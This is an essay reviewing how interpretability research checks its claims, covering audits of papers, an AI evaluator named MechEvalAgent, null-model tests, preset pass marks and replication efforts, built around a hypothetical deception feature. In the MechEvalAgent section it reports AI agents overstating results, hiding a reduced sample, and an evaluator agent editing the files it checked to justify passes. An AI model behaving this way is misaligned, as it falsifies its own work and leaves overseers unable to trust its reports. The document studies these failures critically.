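The two papers that kept scores and causation separate were both about the failings of existing methods. In one, Makelov and colleagues showed that a patch can produce the expected change in a model's behaviour by activating a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. The patch scores well even though it violates the unstated assumption that it leaves other pathways alone.

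Some of the coding in Lin and Liu's audit looks too harsh. The audit records that Wang and colleagues' paper on the indirect-object circuit tested none of the assumptions Lin and Liu list. But Wang and colleagues devised a completeness test, which checks one of those assumptions, and reported that their circuit failed it. Lin and Liu also write that the paper never engaged with the problem of parallel routes, although Wang and colleagues discovered the circuit's backup heads.

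Lin and Liu then had two people independently code 30 papers from only the title, abstract, type of method, venue and year. Neither coder recorded a dedicated section on identification assumptions in any paper, and Lin and Liu treat this as their firmest result. But abstracts hardly ever mention section headings, so the coders would probably have recorded none even if several papers had such a section. The useful evidence on this point still comes from the original ten papers.

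The coders also judged whether each abstract used a score in place of a causal argument. They found that 19 of 30 did when Lin and Liu settled disagreements in the papers' favour, and 26 did when they settled them the other way. The 19 included all six papers on sparse autoencoders but only two of the seven on activation patching. Lin and Liu suggest that earlier work on misleading patches had made activation patching researchers more careful.

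The two coders agreed 57 per cent of the time on how far papers disclosed their assumptions. They would have agreed about 42 per cent of the time by chance, so their agreement was only a quarter of the way from chance to perfect. Lin and Liu take this as further evidence that papers state their assumptions unclearly. It could just as well mean that the coding rules were unclear, or that abstracts contain too little to judge.

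Lin and Liu say that their samples cannot show how common these faults are. They deliberately picked the ten papers to cover several methods and venues, and a different ten could have made the field look better.

Joshi and colleagues had a larger sample of 186 claims, and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. Their figure depends heavily on how one reads a few verbs. The share was 53.5 per cent in the main coding, which the language model Claude Opus 4.5 did under human supervision, and 41.9 per cent when the same model repeated the work through an automated pipeline. The coding rules treated "encodes" as a very strong claim, about what would have happened if a model's activations had been different. But their checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim that needs only a correlation.

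Comparisons within their sample are more informative. Claims went beyond the evidence as often in the body of a paper as in its abstract, so lack of space doesn't explain the strong wording. The average rate of overclaiming was 64 per cent in papers on finding circuits and 35 per cent in papers on applied or production work. There were only seven applied papers, and such papers tend to claim that a tool performs well, not that a model works in a certain way. Still, if practical pressure were the main cause of overclaiming, one would expect the applied papers to have the higher rate.

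### What happened when the code ran

A reader can spot a missing assumption in a paper, but has to check the code to find a missing file or a number that nobody can reproduce. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) introduces MechEvalAgent, an AI evaluator that runs a project's code to look for such problems. The team tested it on 30 research outputs. AI agents had produced 20 of these for the study, ten by trying to repeat published findings and ten by exploring open questions, such as how a model recognises sarcasm. The other ten were the code repositories behind papers by human researchers.

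The evaluator checked whether a project's conclusions matched its results, whether the code ran, and whether the finding held for a new model or example. It also tried to reproduce the results from the plan and the code without seeing the final report.

More than 90 per cent of the projects failed at least one check of reproducibility, and 80 per cent failed at least one check of coherence. This doesn't mean that most of the findings were false, because a block of code could fail for missing a software package or repeating earlier code, and a project failed a check if it did so in any of three runs. A flawless project that faced ten checks in each of three runs would have a 79 per cent chance of at least one recorded failure if the evaluator wrongly failed 5 per cent of checks at random. The human-written repositories passed 79 per cent of their checks on average.

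The individual failures are more revealing:

- An agent studying how a model completes acronyms reported a correlation of 0.66, but rerunning the experiment gave 0.72. The agent had used only the first 20 examples without saying so.
- An agent repeating the indirect-object study wrote that its results strongly supported the hypothesis. Its circuit's score was −4.2 per cent of the full model's, which means that on average the circuit slightly favoured the wrong name.
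- An agent studying unanswerable questions proposed a circuit whose removal did only 0.73 times as much damage as removing random components.
- A human-written repository on erasing concepts from models lacked the code for the probing and attack experiments described in its paper.

All 20 agent-made projects and four of the ten human ones lacked adequate error bars or statistical tests. Agents may repeat conclusions they remember from published papers, which would explain how one agent could declare success despite a negative score. If so, this part of the study is better evidence of the risks of automated research than of the quality of what people publish.

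Three of the researchers also checked the projects by hand, taking 2.2 hours each on average, and found 87 problems. The evaluator found 67 of those, plus 51 that the researchers had missed. The 20 it missed included an agent's claim that a neuron's average effect across all tasks was +0.13, when that number came from a single translation task. The evaluator normally agreed with the human checkers more than 80 per cent of the time, but only about 45 per cent of the time when it wasn't allowed to run code.

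In early runs, the evaluator sometimes edited the files it was checking to justify a pass, until the researchers restricted its access. Its test of whether a finding generalises is easy to pass, because it can try up to three alternatives and only one has to succeed.

### Why the audits cannot show a decline

Finding out whether standards fell would require coders to judge a random sample of papers from each year without knowing the year. None of these teams did this. Lin and Liu did not report results by year, and their coders knew when each paper came out. Joshi and colleagues covered papers from 2021 to 2026 but did not compare earlier papers with later ones.

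Bai and colleagues' sample is even less suitable, because they commissioned two-thirds of it for the study. The ten human repositories cover several years, but running old code in 2026 is not a fair test of how careful people were when they wrote it, because code that worked in 2022 can break when the software it relies on changes. Older projects would then look worse, and the field would appear to have improved even if nobody had become more careful.

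### One claim, several standards

The audits also include proposed improvements, and a hypothetical claim shows how the proposals differ. Suppose a company trains a sparse autoencoder on its chatbot and announces that one feature, D, represents deception. In the company's data, D is active in 90 per cent of lies and 10 per cent of honest answers. Amplifying D makes the model lie more often.

Lin and Liu would ask the company to say in its abstract whether the claim is causal and, if so, what supports it. They would also ask it to list its assumptions in the paper, test at least one, and explain what would change if they were false. The company assumes that D is part of the model and not an artifact of one dictionary, that D can't be split into simpler features, and that amplifying D works through the same mechanism as ordinary lying.

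The company could test the assumption about the dictionary by training a larger autoencoder. Lin and Liu cite Leask and colleagues, who found that about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. If D split into one feature for breaking promises and another for villains in stories, the company would have mislabeled a mixture of the two as deception. This standard catches that kind of mistake because it requires researchers to write down an assumption they would otherwise take for granted.

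Researchers can match their claims to Pearl's levels of association, intervention and counterfactual by choosing words that fit the experiment. Pearl's *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) illustrates association with the example that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss.

The company's figures of 90 and 10 per cent show an association, which supports the claim that D helps to predict lies. The amplification experiment supports the claim that D can cause lies under the conditions tested. Neither result supports the counterfactual claim that, without D, the chatbot would not have falsely told a particular customer that a refund was on its way. Suppose switching off D prevents 30 lies out of 100. The customer's case might be one of the 30 or one of the 70, and the company couldn't tell which from the average.

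To find out, the company would have to rerun that conversation with D switched off and everything else the same. It would also have to decide what "the same" means, because later parts of the model may behave differently once D is off, as backup heads do. This standard catches the error of using an average effect to explain a single event, which is a serious risk when investigators want to know why a model misbehaved.

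### The dead salmon

Those two standards cover what the company says about its evidence. Another proposal is to check whether the same analysis would have found a "deception feature" even if there were none. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The usual analysis found places in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested a great many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared to respond by chance.

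Méloux and colleagues use this story in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) to argue that an explanation of a network is a statistical estimate, and that researchers should report its uncertainty and test it against alternatives. They ran a similar experiment on a version of the language model BERT that had random weights and so had learned nothing. When they fed it 300 sentences from film reviews, some of its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe could predict this better than chance.

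In their framework, an explanation is a simpler model that answers questions about the network. Researchers choose the questions, the kinds of explanation they will allow and a way to measure mistakes. Then:

error of an explanation = average difference between its answers and the network's

If one explanation has the lowest error, the questions are enough to identify it. If several tie, researchers should report all of them. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* gives an example of a tie where every doctor in the data is a man and every man is a doctor. In that data, a neuron that responds to doctors looks exactly like one that responds to men.

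The company's feature could have the same problem if most of the lies in its data came from fiction:

| Text | If D represents deception | If D represents fiction | What D does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A character in a story lies | active | active | active |
| A news report tells the truth | inactive | inactive | inactive |
| A character in a story tells the truth | inactive | active | active |
| The chatbot lies to a customer | active | inactive | inactive |

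Both explanations have an error of zero on the lying character and the news report alone. Adding the other two texts raises the deception explanation's error to 50 per cent and leaves the fiction explanation's at zero. The company could not have separated the two explanations by collecting more data of the original kind.

The company also needs null models. It could shuffle the labels "lie" and "honest" at random, search the whole dictionary again for the feature that best separates them, and repeat this 20 times. The chance of a result this good arising from luck is then roughly:

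p = (1 + number of shuffles that do at least as well as D) ÷ (1 + number of shuffles)

If no shuffle matches D, p is 1/21, or just under 0.05. If one does, p is 2/21, or nearly 0.10, and the company has much less reason to believe that D is special. Shuffling takes little extra work because the company can reuse activations it has already recorded.

Passing this test rules out luck but not a feature that merely responds to words such as "secretly". To rule that out, the company would need to repeat the search on a network with random weights, which still processes the same words. If a feature there separated lies from honest answers equally well, D would be no evidence that the chatbot had learned anything about deception. But if the trained model had learned to recognise stories, comparing it with a random network would not reveal the confusion with fiction, so the company needs well-chosen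 questions as well as null models.

### Pass marks set in advance

Even a company that runs all these tests could decide afterwards what counts as passing. In McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, the remedy is to set numerical pass marks before the analysis. McCann, an independent researcher, trained a small transformer to keep track of nested brackets. An explanation of the network had to meet four marks:

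- Its outputs had to differ from the network's by less than 0.0001 on a standard measure.
- Its weights had to differ from the network's by less than 0.001, also on a standard measure.
- Its predictions of what happens when someone patches a component had to correlate with the measured effects at more than 0.99.
- Its predictions of what happens when someone removes a component had to meet the same mark.

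The explanation failed the test for outputs because the difference was 1.74 times the limit. McCann reports this as a near miss, but without a threshold, a researcher might have called such a close match a success.

The explanation met the other three marks, but for trivial reasons. McCann had built it from the trained network's own weights, so the weights were bound to match. The original method for predicting the effects of patching had failed, with correlations between −0.63 and 0.59 across five networks. McCann replaced it with a method whose predictions equal the measured effects by mathematical identity, apart from small rounding errors. McCann acknowledges that passing these tests shows only that the checking procedure is consistent. When the same explanation was applied to separately trained networks, the correlations were between 0.52 and 0.69, well below the mark.

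Researchers therefore have to set both the number and the procedure in advance, and make sure that a wrong explanation could fail the test. The company might commit to testing D on kinds of lie absent from its original data, and require that switching D off prevent at least half of them. If it prevented only 30 per cent, the claim would have failed, and the company could not then quietly call D "a feature related to deception" and announce a success. This standard exposes criteria that change after the test, but it doesn't help researchers decide what the criteria should be.

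### Review that continues after publication

Some mistakes become apparent only after other people have used a result. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, by Lan and colleagues, proposes a public platform where researchers could post replications, failed attempts and small corrections at any time. Researchers already share much of this material, but it is scattered across forum posts, chat servers and private messages. Users would also debate guidelines on the platform and revise them as evidence came in. The platform would credit people for partial contributions, because checking somebody else's work currently does little to advance a career.

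Each claim on the platform would link to the experiments and assumptions it depends on. The entry for D might include the assumption that the company's two sets of texts differ only in honesty. If a student found that nearly all the lies came from stories, the platform would mark the claim as doubtful and alert the people following that claim. They might include engineers who had built a lie detector on D without ever reading the original paper closely.

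In early 2026, *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications* announced an application for funding to start a replication team and said that nobody was systematically verifying empirical AI safety papers. In *zroe1's Shortform*, the forum user zroe1 described a popular paper as mostly false, with good-looking statistics that came from a very specific evaluation setup. When asked, zroe1 declined to name the paper, so nobody else could check the accusation. Another user offered 500 dollars for a replication, with half payable only if the original finding failed. That condition rewards scepticism, but it also gives the replicator a reason to want the finding to fail.

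Second Look Research, which aims to publish open replications of interpretability and other AI safety research, ran a fellowship for this purpose in summer 2026. Its researchers found that the results of Google's experiments on monitoring a model's written reasoning still held for GPT-5.5, a much more capable model than those originally tested. They have also argued for repeating work on "filler tokens", meaningless text that can let a model do more computation before it answers. These are useful checks on what models write and how well they perform, but neither tests a published claim about a feature or a circuit.

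### Freedom, false assurance and tools that work

Researchers who are still working out what to measure have reason to be wary of fixed standards. A rule written in 2023 might have required every new autoencoder to reach a certain reconstruction score, which would have entrenched a measure that Google DeepMind's team later said had slowed its work. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* accepts that a new field benefits from freedom, but argues that interpretability researchers now have enough experience to agree on minimal guidelines, which they could revise.

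*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* addresses the worry more directly by exempting exploratory work. The company's researchers could study D however they liked and publish what they noticed, and would need controls only when they claimed that D represents deception. This seems the right point at which to require controls, though it depends on researchers labelling their work honestly and on readers noticing the label. An announcement that a company has found "a possible deception feature" might well lead to the same headlines as a claim that it has found one.

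Checklists can also make weak work look sound. Lin and Liu concede that authors might paste in standard paragraphs about assumptions, and want reviewers to look for real tests instead. McCann's trivial passes show how easily people can take reassurance from a number, even when the researcher is candid. Bai and colleagues note that leading machine-learning conferences already ask authors about statistical significance, yet four of the ten human-written repositories fell short on it. They say that passing their evaluator's checks doesn't guarantee good research, but that a failed check identifies a specific problem to fix. A checklist is much less likely to mislead when people use it to find faults rather than to certify results.

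The hardest objection to answer comes from engineers, who may not care what D represents. If D catches lies, the company can use it. Lin and Liu agree that authors who make no causal claim don't need to supply causal assumptions. Joshi and colleagues even cite a paper on probes in production as an example of careful wording, because it describes how well the probes perform without making claims about how the model works.

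But a claim that D works should also specify where and how often. For example, D caught 90 per cent of the lies in one dataset and raised false alarms on 10 per cent of honest answers. Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a test task is useful only if it carries over to the situations people care about, and that this depends on why the method succeeded. If D responds to fiction, it will miss the chatbot's lies to customers, and the company couldn't tell this from D's score on the original data. The company could discover the problem by testing D on real conversations, without any theory of causation. It would need an explanation mainly for situations it can't test in advance, which are the ones that most concern safety researchers.

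### Little sign of adoption

None of these proposals reports that a conference or laboratory has adopted it. Lin and Liu recommend that NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, the main machine-learning conferences, add their questions to existing submission checklists. The public review platform had no user community when Lan and colleagues proposed it, and they planned to test interest with surveys and workshops.

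Individual practices have spread further than the formal standards. Several teams have run their methods on random networks, DeepMind's team made comparison with baselines central to its programme, and Anthropic sought an outside review of the J-lens. These researchers chose to do so, and no rule required them to. Barez and colleagues published notebooks that reproduce key findings from the methods they survey, which should make checking easier for newcomers. They also proposed another evaluation framework and wrote that the field's standards were "still evolving".
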